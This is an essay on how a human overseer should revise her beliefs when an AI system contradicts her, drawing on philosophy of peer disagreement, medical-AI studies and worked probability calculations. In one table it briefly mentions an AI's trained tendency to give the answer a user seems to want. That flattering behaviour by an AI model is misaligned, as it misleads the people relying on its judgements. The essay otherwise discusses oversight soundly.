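# How a Rational Overseer Should Update When an AI System Contradicts Them

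## What is the overseer's problem?

People who supervise AI systems sometimes check a system's work, reach a different answer, and must decide how far to change their minds. Philosophers ask the same question about disagreements with experts and between equals, statisticians have worked out ways to combine the verdicts of fallible judges, and psychologists have run experiments on people who receive advice from machines. The question gets harder as AI systems become, on average, better judges than the people who supervise them.

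Suppose a reviewer at a software company must decide whether a proposed change to a program contains a security flaw. She reads the code and judges it safe, but an AI system examines the same change and judges that it contains a flaw. On comparable yes/no questions in the past, she was right 80% of the time and the AI 95%. The reviewer is the overseer, meaning the person who judges an AI system's output and can accept, reject or correct it. The AI has contradicted her, meaning that its judgement is incompatible with one she had already formed on the same question. Since the question has only two answers, exactly one of them is right.

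### Two rules that seem to settle it

One obvious rule is to trust whichever of the two has the better record. If their past accuracy holds, always following the AI produces five wrong calls in every hundred, while always following the reviewer produces twenty. A more sophisticated policy would have to produce fewer than five to improve on this rule.

But 95% is an average over all the past questions, and today's question belongs to the minority on which the two judges differ. If both answered the same hundred questions, and one got twenty wrong and the other five, they differed on twenty-five at most. The odds that the AI is right when they differ are nearly five to one if the two make their mistakes independently, and something else if they don't. The reviewer may also know something that bears on this change in particular. For example, the AI may have received only the edited files, while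 she knows that a setting elsewhere blocks outside access to that part of the program. Finally, the rule is to side with the AI, but it doesn't specify whether she should end up nearly certain of the flaw or only leaning towards it.

The other obvious rule is that the human decides. This settles who signs the approval, but she still has to work out what to approve. If she always backs her own view, the company's error rate stays at twenty in a hundred, because the AI's verdict can only change the outcome when it differs from hers, and she ignores it in those cases. If she always defers to the AI, her own review changes no outcome and the company could drop it. Most of the value of pairing her with the AI therefore depends on how she handles contradictions.

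The overseer can give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, which is automation bias, or less, which is dismissal. Experimenters have documented both errors. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) describes much the same pair. Blind deference can lead people to rely on systems with hidden errors, while irrational scepticism leads them to reject better judgements in favour of less reliable human reasoning.

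Whether either one is an error depends on how much weight the person gave the AI's judgment, not on how the case turned out. If the reviewer follows the AI and the code turns out to be safe, that mistake alone doesn't show automation bias, because even a source that is right 95% of the time is sometimes wrong. It takes many cases to tell whether she gives the AI too much weight. The same person can also make both errors in one week, by deferring to the AI on obscure cryptographic code, where it is weak, and dismissing its warnings about routine memory handling, where it is strong.

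### The basic terms

A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Before she saw the AI's verdict, the reviewer might have had a credence of 0.2 that the change contained a flaw. Asking how far she should move means asking how far above 0.2 her credence should end up. Reviewers with credences of 0.02 and 0.45 would both call the change "safe", so we can't tell from that word alone how likely they think a flaw is.

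A track record consists of a person's or system's past judgements that someone has since shown to be right or wrong. If the reviewer has judged 500 changes, and outside testers later tested 100 of them and confirmed her verdict on 80, her record is 80 out of 100. The other 400 verdicts don't count, however confident she was in them.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. A reviewer who is "90% sure" of each of fifty verdicts, and is right about forty-five, is well calibrated at that level. Calibration differs from accuracy: an AI that is right 95% of the time but attaches 99.9% confidence to every answer is accurate but overconfident. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

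Deference means forming a belief by following another's judgement because of who or what gives it. Most patients defer when they accept a radiologist's reading of a scan they could not read themselves. If the AI's report points to a particular line of code, and the reviewer sees for herself that the program never checks the length of the input, she has changed her mind without deferring, because her new belief rests on what she saw in the code. If she looks, still sees nothing wrong, and raises her credence anyway because the AI is usually right, she is deferring, though possibly only in part.

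Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than they do. A company might have a second AI system look for mistakes in the first one's security report, so that the reviewer has to judge a few specific criticisms instead of ten thousand lines of code. The reviewer who is right 80% of the time is a mild case of the problem these methods address. She is less accurate than the system she oversees, but she does much better than a coin toss and can often check the answer later. Harder cases lack one or both of these advantages.

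### Belief, action and authority

Arguments about whether to "trust the AI" often conflate what the overseer should believe, what she should do, and who has the authority to decide.

What the reviewer should believe, what she should do and who has the authority to decide are separate questions in the example. Suppose the verdicts were reversed, so that the reviewer suspects a flaw and the AI finds none. She might give the AI's record its full weight, lower her credence in the flaw to 0.2, and still hold the change back for a day, because the program handles payments and a one-in-five chance of a leak is far too high. She could consistently believe that the AI is probably right and act as if it were wrong. The company may also have a rule that only the head of security can release code over an open warning, in which case neither the reviewer's credence nor her view of the risks determines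 whether the code is released. The rule may be a good one even if the head of security is the company's worst judge of code, since it also fixes who must answer for the result.

Medicine has the most developed discussion of such disagreements. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, sort existing proposals into three groups: the clinician should defer to the AI, the clinician should be able to overrule it, or a second clinician should break the tie. They treat these as competing proposals and judge all three inadequate, though they grant that each may suit some situations. Part of the trouble is arguably that the proposals answer different questions.

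The case for deferring is mainly about belief. Pozzi and colleagues cite the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, who hold that a practitioner who meets her obligations as a knower will align her verdict with that of a superior AI system. They also worry that doing so will violate the principles of patient-centred medicine, which is a doubt about action. The power to overrule, which ethical guidelines and the European Union's AI Act require, concerns authority and is compatible with almost any view of when a sensible clinician would use it. The second-opinion rule, proposed by Kempt and Nagel, concerns action. Under this rule, a physician whose diagnosis differs from the AI's consults another physician. That may well be wise, but it leaves open what the first physician should think in the meantime, and how the two should weigh their joint opinion against a system that has outperformed both.

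Responsibility also complicates the problem because, as Pozzi and colleagues point out, a physician must be able to answer to the patient by reconstructing the reasons for a treatment, and an opaque system may supply none. This is a drawback of acting on the AI's output and a reason to want explanations, but it isn't evidence that the output is false. A physician who lowers her credence in a diagnosis because she would find it awkward to defend is confusing how easily she could defend it with how likely it is to be true.

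### Facts and recommendations

The reviewer's question, whether an attacker can use the change to read another customer's data, has a factual answer. Whether the company should release the change on Friday also depends on how much the company cares about delay, risk and its customers' privacy.

The two sorts mix in a medical case that Pozzi and colleagues construct. A 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a racing heart. A scan shows a small clot in one of the smaller arteries of the lung. A hypothetical AI system, well validated and in routine use for over five years, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The experienced physician prefers no drugs and close monitoring. Untreated, an acute clot in the lung can have a death rate as high as 30%, but clots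 as small as this one may not always need treatment, especially in people who bleed easily. The research is mixed and the guidelines allow discretion. The patient is afraid of blood thinners after bad experiences.

The physician and the AI system agree that there is a clot. Their disagreement is partly factual, about how likely the clot is to grow and how likely the drug is to cause a serious bleed. A large body of past cases is strong evidence on those points, and the AI may well have the advantage. The rest of the disagreement is about how to weigh one harm against another for a particular patient, who has views about it. Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is a suitable measure for diagnoses but a less suitable one for treatment recommendations. Scoring a judge as right 95% of the time requires a set of correct answers to compare against. If the "correct" treatment is whatever senior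 physicians chose, then the 95% measures agreement with senior physicians, and a dissenting overseer may reasonably ask why their priorities should bind this patient.

A claim worded as fact can also depend on values. Security teams differ, for example, on whether exposing an internal version number counts as a flaw. If the reviewer uses one definition and the AI's instructions contain the other, the reviewer and the AI will reach conflicting verdicts even though they agree about everything the code does. It is worth ruling out a difference in definitions before anyone revises a credence.

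### What an average says about one patient

The overseer's problem is already practical in medical diagnosis, where answers can be checked against known diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which appeared in October alongside a paper in *Science*, reports that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, found the right answer in 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system works in steps, using a simulated panel of clinical experts to choose what to ask about the patient's history, decide which tests to order, and revise its hypotheses as results come in. The 304 hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*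 (2026) adds that physicians without reference materials scored 22%, and that on more typical emergency cases the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These are large gaps, and a generalist who ignored them would be guilty of dismissal. That same generalist might then see a patient, have one diagnosis in mind, and find a different one on the screen.

The averages don't show how often the physicians and the AI were right on the same cases. Suppose, for simplicity, that one physician and the AI diagnose the same hundred hard cases, and that the AI gets 83 right and the physician 36, matching the averages. The AI might be right on all 36 cases that the physician gets right. Then the physician would never be right when the AI is wrong, and both would be wrong on 17 cases. They could still disagree on those 17, because they are naming diseases rather than answering a yes/no question. Or the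 physician might be right on all 17 cases that the AI misses, leaving 64 that only the AI gets right. Then, when only one of them is right, it would be the physician about a fifth of the time, which is often enough to justify another test before the physician gives up a diagnosis.

The physician also has to decide which average applies. The gap is 47 percentage points on the journal's cases and 33 on the emergency ones, but the patient comes from neither set. The physician isn't the average physician either. EconoTimes notes that Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians and did not include teams of specialists, so the 36% applies only loosely to a cardiologist looking at a heart problem.

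The physician may also have evidence that the AI did not receive. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a separate comparison in which the AI also did better, but the researchers emphasised that it relied on text alone, whereas clinicians have to attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. Lange says users have grounds for withholding or revisiting deference when they hold independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. How much the extra evidence should count depends on whether it bears on the diagnosis. A strange rash that nobody typed in probably does, but a general feeling that the patient "doesn't look the type" may be worth very little, and the generalists in Microsoft's study presumably also had hunches on the cases they got wrong.

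Finally, the simulation ended at the diagnosis, so it did not establish whether patients would have received better treatment or fared better afterwards. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients would interact with the system and researchers would compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. If the researchers also follow up to learn which diagnosis was correct, they will be able to count two things the averages leave out, which are how often the physician and the system disagree about the same real patient and how often each is right when they disagree.

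## What do theories of disagreement between equals say, and is an AI an equal?

Philosophers of disagreement usually begin with a simple case, in which two parties have the same information and have been right equally often when they differed. They call such parties epistemic peers. An AI system and its overseer are rarely so evenly matched, so the rules philosophers propose for peers help an overseer only if they also work for unequal parties.

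### Splitting the bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who agree to split a restaurant bill evenly after adding a 20% tip. One diner works out the shares in his head and gets $43 each. A friend does the same and gets $45. The two have done this many times and usually agreed. When they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is tired tonight, has drunk more wine than the other, or feels any surer than usual. Christensen concludes that the diner should give the two figures roughly equal credence, even though his calculation still looks fine to him.

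The Equal Weight View extends this verdict to peers in general. It combines three claims, about defeat, equal weight and independence. First, a peer's disagreement is a defeater, meaning information that removes or weakens the reason to rely on a source, in this case the diner's own arithmetic. Second, the diner should give his friend's answer as much weight as his own. Third, he must set aside his own reasoning about the bill when he judges how likely his friend is to be right.

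The argument depends mainly on the independence principle. Without it, the diner could argue that the answer is $43, that his friend said $45, and that his friend has therefore made a mistake. Christensen points out in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that a non-expert could use the same reasoning to dismiss any number of experts.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, turns the view into a formula:

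Once I learn that we disagree, my credence that I am right should equal my prior credence that I would be right in a disagreement of this kind.

"Prior" means before thinking the question through. Someone who has already done so has to set that reasoning aside and ask what she would expect without it. The "kind" of disagreement covers circumstances such as how much scratch paper each person had, how much coffee each drank, how confident each felt, and whether the sum involves carrying many 1s. It doesn't cover the steps of the calculation, because taking those into account would mean working out the disputed answer again.

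Elga also defines a peer in an unusual way. Two people are peers on a question if, supposing they disagree about it, each is equally likely to be mistaken. Intelligence and diligence matter only insofar as they affect how often each is right when the two disagree.

In the main argument for the view, two friends who regard each other as peers judge who won each of a long series of horse races, without learning the official results. Suppose that one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about seventy and would conclude that she was the better judge, though she had never checked her verdicts against the official results. Elga calls this absurd, and that seems right. An overseer makes the same mistake if she counts every contradiction as an error by the AI and then trusts it less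 because it makes so many errors.

### The case for standing firm

Philosophers who hold steadfast views think a person can sometimes reasonably keep her opinion when a peer rejects it. One argument is that everyone has to reason from her own point of view. Christensen quotes the philosopher Richard Foley, who holds that when someone with no special credentials disagrees with me, that person "has become unreliable" from my point of view. But the other person can say the same about me. If two equally good watches show 4:10 and 4:20, the one on my wrist is no more likely to be right. Christensen adds that two forecasters with equal records would agree beforehand that, if they disagreed, each was equally likely to be wrong. Each already knew that she would find her own argument convincing when that happened, so finding it convincing now is no reason to change the estimate.

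Another argument is that both parties may keep their opinions, because the same evidence can reasonably support different ones. Christensen tests this on two doctors who have studied the same patient. One gives diagnosis A a credence of 65% and the other gives it 35%, because they weigh simplicity and fit with the data differently. The treatment for A is excruciating, and the first doctor can hardly order it while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's opinion equally well. Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the Equal Weight View needs the assumption that any body of evidence supports exactly one degree of confidence, and he rejects that assumption. Christensen also once thought that the question of whether evidence can support different opinions was closely related to the question of how to respond to disagreement, but he said in an interview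 with 3:16 AM that he now considers them pretty much separate.

Kelly has a stronger objection, which grants that assumption. Two people study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis. One reads it correctly and arrives at 0.2, while the other misreads it and arrives at 0.8. If both move to 0.5, their conclusion depends only on their initial opinions, not on the evidence. The problem is worse if both misread the evidence. Suppose it supports 0.3, but they arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. If they average their opinions to 0.8, the Equal Weight View seems to imply that their confidence is reasonable, even though the evidence doesn't support it.

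Kelly instead proposes the total evidence view, which treats another person's verdict as one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. On this view, even a mathematician who has found a valid proof should lose confidence if one colleague after another examines it and declares it unsound. But the proof still counts as evidence, and how much it counts depends on how strong it is and how many people have independently rejected it.

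Christensen replies that moving to 0.5 is the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, but doesn't guarantee that the resulting belief is justified. Whoever misread the original evidence still has a separate reason to correct that mistake. This seems right, and it brings the two sides closer together, since neither wants the reviewer to ignore what she saw in the code.

They still differ over whether the reviewer may give her own reading extra weight when it is in fact correct. Kelly thinks she may, because a person who recognises what the evidence supports usually has better grounds for thinking she has read it correctly than a person who has misread it. But Kelly concedes that misreading the evidence can feel exactly the same as reading it correctly, and the reviewer needs a theory of disagreement mainly because she can't tell which she has done. Christensen gives the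 example of a doctor who works out a dose and then learns that she had earlier taken a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes at such tasks. She ought to have the dose checked, even if she is in the 1% who don't make mistakes.

Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, argues that how much a disagreement should move a person depends on how much justified confidence she has and on what she knows about her own situation. Ferrari and Pedersen, in *Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, illustrate this with Jen and Joe, who are sitting at a dining table when Joe remarks that their flatmate Sarah is enjoying her pasta. Jen doesn't see Sarah there. She knows that she herself is sober, has good eyesight and has never hallucinated, but she doesn't know the same about Joe. On Lackey's view, this knowledge breaks the symmetry between them, so Jen may go on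 believing that Sarah isn't there. Such knowledge wouldn't help with hard mental arithmetic, where neither party has much justified confidence.

The verdict about Jen is surely correct, but the rule behind it may allow too much. Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, objects that this kind of personal information always seems to break the symmetry, so anyone with high justified confidence could dismiss a peer. The problem is worse with AI, because a reviewer always knows more about how alert she is than about what is going on inside an AI system, even if the system has been right in every previous disagreement.

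### An absurd answer

A variant of the restaurant case challenges the independence principle. In it, the friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. The diner can obviously dismiss this. But if his reason is that a share can't be more than the total, he seems to be using his own reasoning about the bill to discredit his friend, which the principle forbids.

Christensen answers that the diner's justification comes from the kind of reasoning he used. Comparing a share with the total is much less prone to error than mental arithmetic, and the friend has probably not done it. Someone could know both facts without knowing what anyone owes. Elga reaches the same verdict with the formula, using answers of $28 and $280. Before doing the sum, the diner would have expected to be right if they disagreed and his friend's answer struck him as insane. If each found the other's answer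 insane, and past disputes of that sort had gone either way equally often, the odds would be even again. Kelly gives the simplest explanation, that the total on the bill is overwhelming evidence against $450, whoever believes it.

Even a very confident person should sometimes give ground when an equal disagrees. Christensen describes a lottery with a million tickets, in which each ticket carries three six-digit numbers and their sum is the entry. I add up the numbers on my friend's ticket, find that the sum doesn't match the winning number, and am at least 99.9999% sure that she has lost. Then she does the addition and announces that she has won. Unless she's joking, I should become much less confident, because the answer now depends on which of us added correctly. Christensen also imagines two people who can "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime and are very rarely wrong. If they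 disagree about a number, each should become less confident, however obvious the answer still seems.

So an overseer can't reject an AI's answer just because it looks ridiculous to her. If the AI reports a flaw in a function that the program doesn't contain, she can confirm the mistake with a text search. If it reports a bizarre interaction between two modules, she has only her sense that this couldn't happen, so she needs to know how often that sense has been right before.

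### When the theory itself is in dispute

The Equal Weight View is itself controversial among philosophers who seem to be each other's peers. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, argues that this makes its advice incoherent. Apollo has a credence of 0.7 that a baseball star will play tonight, and his peer Telemachus has 0.3. Apollo accepts the Equal Weight View, so he moves to 0.5. But Telemachus and another friend reject the view, so by its own standard Apollo should be only 50% confident in it. The rival theory they prefer would leave him at 0.7, since he read the evidence correctly. If he gives each theory half his confidence, he should apparently settle on 0.6, but the Equal Weight View still recommends 0.5.

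Apollo can't escape by applying the view to the dispute about the view itself. His opponents have no confidence in it and see no reason to compromise, so each round of splitting the difference halves his confidence, from 0.5 to 0.25 and so on. Weatherson notes that the process stabilises only when Apollo has given up the view.

In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) accepts that a policy of giving ground in every disagreement fails for this reason. He proposes that people give ground on many matters but not on how to respond to disagreement itself. This looks like special pleading, and Weatherson asks why, if we can hold firm on that question, we can't hold firm on some ordinary one. But Weatherson has softened his own conclusion, and now thinks the argument counts against one motivation for the Equal Weight View, not against the view itself.

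The dispute matters less to a code reviewer than to a philosopher, because outside testers can eventually establish whether the reviewer or the AI was right about the code. The reviewer can therefore compare policies for handling contradictions by counting the errors each would have produced, even if philosophers never agree on why the best one works.

### Is an AI a peer?

Ferrari and Pedersen set out the standard definition, under which peers are equally familiar with the evidence and equal in intellectual qualities such as competence and freedom from bias. Hardly any two people meet this definition, as Matheson suggests in *Disagreement*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists the main factors that affect how likely someone is to answer a question correctly. A human reviewer and an AI system differ on nearly all of them, and each often has the advantage in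 some respects.

| Factor | Where the AI may be ahead | Where the reviewer may be ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | It can take in every file in its input | She knows about settings that nobody showed it |
| Background knowledge | Published flaws in thousands of other programs | How this company's customers use this one |
| Ability | Routine memory handling | Obscure cryptographic code |
| Time | It reads ten thousand lines in minutes | She can come back to a puzzle over several days |
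| Attention | It doesn't get bored or interrupted | She can stop to ask why an odd line is there |
| Bias | It has no friendship with the programmer | She has no trained tendency to give the answer a user seems to want |

The entries will vary by system and reviewer. For instance, an AI agent that can search the whole codebase may find the setting that the reviewer thought only she knew about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that inequalities can cancel out, so two parties can be equally likely to be right without matching on any single factor. An AI could therefore be a peer in Elga's sense. But nobody can tell from the table whether it is one, because there is no common scale for comparing a missing file with a lapse of attention. It's more practical to count how often each party has been right in past disagreements. The encyclopedia describes two students, Janice and Danny,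 who know that when they have disagreed on maths problems, Janice has been right 40% of the time, Danny 40%, and neither of them 20%. They can treat each other as peers on the next problem without comparing their brains or study habits.

A count of this kind applies only to similar questions. If a reviewer and an AI are equally accurate on the same set of yes/no questions, each was right in exactly half of their disagreements. But the AI may have been right in nearly all the disagreements about memory handling and wrong in nearly all those about cryptography, in which case the two are not peers on either topic.

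On some questions, it is also hard to judge someone's reliability by counting correct answers. Elga describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't regard her as a peer on abortion. If Ann tries to set those issues aside, she has no definite opinion about how reliable Beth is. An overseer could be in the same position if an AI contradicts her about whether a product should track its users. Elga accepts that, as a result, people will mostly defer on such matters to those who already share their outlook. That would be a poor way to choose an AI adviser, which is another reason to separate the factual parts of a dispute from the rest.

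### Does an AI need beliefs?

The theories above are about two people who each believe something, and an AI system may have no beliefs. Kelly considers a home-made weather machine that enters a certain state before rain. Rain follows that state 70% of the time, which makes the machine about as reliable as Kelly and his peers are at forecasting. He asks why a peer's opinion should count for more than the machine's state if both predict rain equally well. A defender of the Equal Weight View might call the machine a robot peer. Kelly finds this somewhat desperate, since the machine no more forms a belief than litmus paper does when it turns red.

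But his own example suggests that a verdict's weight as evidence doesn't depend on belief. A forecaster's opinion is evidence of rain because it correlates with rain, and the AI's verdict is evidence for the same reason. Elga's formula requires only an output that can be right or wrong and a prior estimate of how often it is right in such disagreements. So the reviewer has no reason to discount the AI's verdict merely because the AI doesn't believe it.

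The absence of a settled opinion could also matter because Matheson's account of a perfectly symmetrical disagreement requires each party to have as good a reason to think the other holds the opposing view as to think she holds her own. A language model might report a flaw and then report none when the reviewer rewords her request. It is then unclear whether the AI has contradicted her, or which answer its track record applies to. Running the same model ten times doesn't give her ten peers either. As Kelly observes, if two individuals are bound to respond to evidence in the same way, their agreement is one piece of evidence, not two.

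### When the parties are unequal

Splitting the difference is the wrong rule when one party is more reliable than the other. If the reviewer's credence in a flaw is 0.2 and the AI's is 0.9, the midpoint is 0.55, whether the AI has been right in half of their past disagreements or nearly all of them. In Christensen's example of the two doctors, if the colleague who favours diagnosis B is slightly more reliable, the first doctor should treat the patient for B, which means moving more than halfway. Matheson argues that someone who is only slightly more reliable than the person contradicting her may move less than halfway, but still has to move considerably.

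Averaging can fail even between equals. In an example from Christensen, I am 92% confident of something, having allowed for my own tendency to make mistakes, and then learn that a peer has independently arrived at 91%. Her opinion is a sign that I haven't made a mistake, so my confidence should rise above 92%, but averaging would lower it.

Elga's formula has neither problem, because it doesn't require the parties to be equal. Elga gives the example of a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. If I was 80% confident beforehand that she would be the one mistaken if we disagreed in hot weather, I should be 80% confident of it when we do. With a superior adviser, the same rule leaves me less than 50% confident that I am right. It doesn't require me to replace my own reasons entirely with the adviser's verdict, as the separate doctrine of preemption does. The reviewer can therefore use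 the formula with an AI that is better than she is, worse, or better only on some kinds of code, as long as she has an estimate of how often it is right when it contradicts her. Elga doesn't say how to arrive at that estimate, which he calls a "huge, difficult, and domain-specific matter".

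## How much weight should the AI get if both records are known?

To apply Elga's formula, the reviewer needs to know how often the AI is right when it contradicts her. She can calculate this if she knows both records, but not from the two accuracy figures alone. Real track records also leave those figures uncertain, so it helps to start by treating 80% and 95% as exact.

### Independent mistakes

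Suppose the reviewer and the AI make mistakes independently, so that when one misjudges a change, the other is no more likely to misjudge it too. The AI is then right and the reviewer wrong on 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of changes, while the reviewer is right and the AI wrong on 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. They disagree on 23% of changes, and the AI is right in 19 out of 23 disagreements, or 83%.

The general rule is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An accuracy of 95% is 19 to 1, and 80% is 4 to 1. If a is the AI's accuracy and h is the human's, the odds that the AI is right when they disagree are

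[a / (1 − a)] ÷ [h / (1 − h)]

Here the odds of a flaw are 19 ÷ 4, or 4.75 to 1, which is a probability of 4.75 ÷ 5.75, or about 0.83. The reviewer should therefore raise their credence in a flaw from 0.2 to about 0.83, provided that flawed and safe changes are equally common.

That is a large shift, but it still falls well short of 0.95. The AI's 95% accuracy includes many easy changes that both judges get right, and those never produce a disagreement. How far the figure drops depends on the reviewer's accuracy. If she were no better than a coin toss, her dissent would carry no information and the figure would stay at 95%. If she were as accurate as the AI, the odds would be even, as they are between peers.

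The calculation requires the reviewer to treat her own verdict like a reading from an instrument with a known error rate. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) discusses whether people should see themselves this way. It seems that someone who does can't reasonably trust her own convictions over another person's unless she already had reason to think herself more likely to be right. That seems acceptable when both records are known, because the reviewer then has a reason to favour one party, in this case the AI.

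### Overlapping mistakes

The reviewer's and the AI's mistakes probably aren't independent, because obscure code is hard for both and a misleading comment may fool both. Suppose each keeps the same overall accuracy, but they are both wrong on 4% of changes instead of the 1% that independence implies.

| Out of 100 changes | Independent mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 76 | 79 |
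| Only the AI right | 19 | 16 |
| Only the reviewer right | 4 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 4 |
| AI right when they disagree | 83% | 94% |
| Both wrong when they agree | 1.3% | 4.8% |

Sharing mistakes with the reviewer makes the AI more reliable in disagreements because it makes so few mistakes overall. In a hundred changes, the AI makes five mistakes and the reviewer makes twenty. If they share four, there is only one change on which she is right and the AI is wrong, but sixteen on which the AI could correct her.

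If she shared all five of the AI's mistakes, the AI would be right in every disagreement. If she shared none, it would be right in 20 disagreements out of 25. From the two accuracy figures alone, she can conclude only that the AI is right in 80% to 100% of disagreements, depending on how many mistakes they share. If they were equally accurate, sharing more mistakes would make disagreements rarer, but each would still be right in half of them.

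Overlapping mistakes also make agreement less reassuring. When the mistakes are independent, a verdict both judges share is wrong 1.3% of the time. With the larger overlap, it is wrong 4.8% of the time, hardly better than the AI's 5% error rate without human review.

The overlap in the table is realistic. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, where 0 means that two judges' mistakes are independent and 1 means that they always err together. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between people and AI models making judgements about AI safety. Human committees were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their mistakes were independent. When only one was right, it was the model 55% of the time.

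On other tasks, the two sides' mistakes overlap little more than chance would predict. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares an AI system with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 research pitches in management. Both were right on 24 pitches, only the AI on 32, and only the experts on 13. Both were wrong on 20, and if their mistakes were independent, that number would be about 19. Of the 45 pitches that only one side got right, the AI was right on 71%, close to the 70% that the formula for independent mistakes predicts.

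So an overseer can't assume that the overlap on one task will hold on another. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that hospitals measure the overlap on their own cases before they introduce an AI system. They note that a second reasoner reduces error only to the extent that it fails differently from the first.

This also affects how much the reviewer should worry if several AI systems contradict her. In the AI safety study, the correlation between Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60, higher than the correlation between either model and the humans. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If three such models contradict her, the evidence against her is much closer to that of one contradiction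 than of three. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they share more of their errors.

Changing the instructions doesn't reliably help either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI forecasting errors also tend to be positively correlated. Prompting the models to anticipate human mistakes, argue against the human's reasoning, or rely on different information left the correlation positive in all but one case.

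### Flaws are rarer than safe changes

The 83% figure averages over two kinds of disagreement. Either the AI reports a flaw and the reviewer finds none, or the reviewer reports a flaw and the AI finds none. The difference matters if flaws are rare. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes contain a flaw. Suppose also that the AI is right on 95% of both flawed and safe changes, that the reviewer is right on 80% of both, and that their mistakes are independent among flawed changes and among safe ones.

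| Disagreement | Flawed changes | Safe changes | Chance that the AI is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI reports a flaw, reviewer finds none | 19 | 36 | 0.35 |
| AI finds no flaw, reviewer reports one | 4 | 171 | 0.98 |

The AI is almost certainly right when it clears a change that the reviewer has flagged, but probably wrong when it flags one that she has cleared, even though it is a much better judge than she is. Safe changes outnumber flawed ones nine to one, so even a 5% false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

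But she shouldn't ignore the AI's warning. Of the 740 changes she clears, 20 contain a flaw, so after her own review her credence in a flaw should be about 0.03. The AI's report raises it to 0.35. She should still think the change is probably safe, but a flaw is now about thirteen times as likely as before.

The calculation also assumes that the AI is equally accurate on flawed and safe changes. If all 50 of its mistakes per thousand changes were missed flaws, it would never raise a false alarm, and the reviewer should believe every flaw it reports. If all 50 were false alarms, it would be right only a third of the time when it reported a flaw and she found none. It would be 95% accurate in both cases, so the reviewer also needs to know how often it misses flaws and how often it raises false alarms.

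### When the reviewer is unusually sure

The reviewer's 80% accuracy is an average over changes where she was nearly guessing and changes where she had hardly any doubt. If she is well calibrated, she can use her confidence in the current case instead. Suppose she is 99% sure that today's change is safe, and the AI, with its usual 95% accuracy, reports a flaw. Her odds are 99 to 1 and the AI's are 19 to 1, so the probability that she is right is 99 ÷ 118, or 0.84. She should keep her verdict but be less sure of it. If she had been only 60% sure, the probability that the AI is right would be 0.93.

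This assumes that the AI is still only 95% accurate on the changes she feels sure about, but it may do better on them. Suppose she is 99% sure about each of 1,000 changes and gets ten wrong, while the AI gets those ten right and makes five mistakes on the rest. They disagree fifteen times, and she is wrong in ten of those cases even though her confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### Combining two credences

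If the AI gives its own credence in a flaw, the reviewer needs a way to combine it with hers. Averaging the two is called linear pooling. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose multiplying the odds. They call their rule "upco", after the title, and others call it multiplicative pooling. If the reviewer's credence is p and the AI's is q, the combined credence is

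pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

With credences of 0.4 and 0.8, linear pooling gives 0.6. Upco multiplies the odds, 2 to 3 and 4 to 1, to get 8 to 3, or about 0.73. For a reviewer at 0.2 and an AI at 0.95, upco gives about 0.83. The calculation for independent mistakes gives the same result because it also multiplies odds.

Upco is a shortcut for standard Bayesian updating. When the reviewer learns the AI's credence, she should multiply her odds by the probability that the AI would report that credence if there is a flaw, divided by the probability that it would do so if there isn't. With Upco, she uses the AI's own odds as this ratio, so she takes a credence of 0.8 to be four times as likely if the change is flawed as if it is safe. Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule to people who can't carry out the full calculation, and they don't claim that it is always reasonable.

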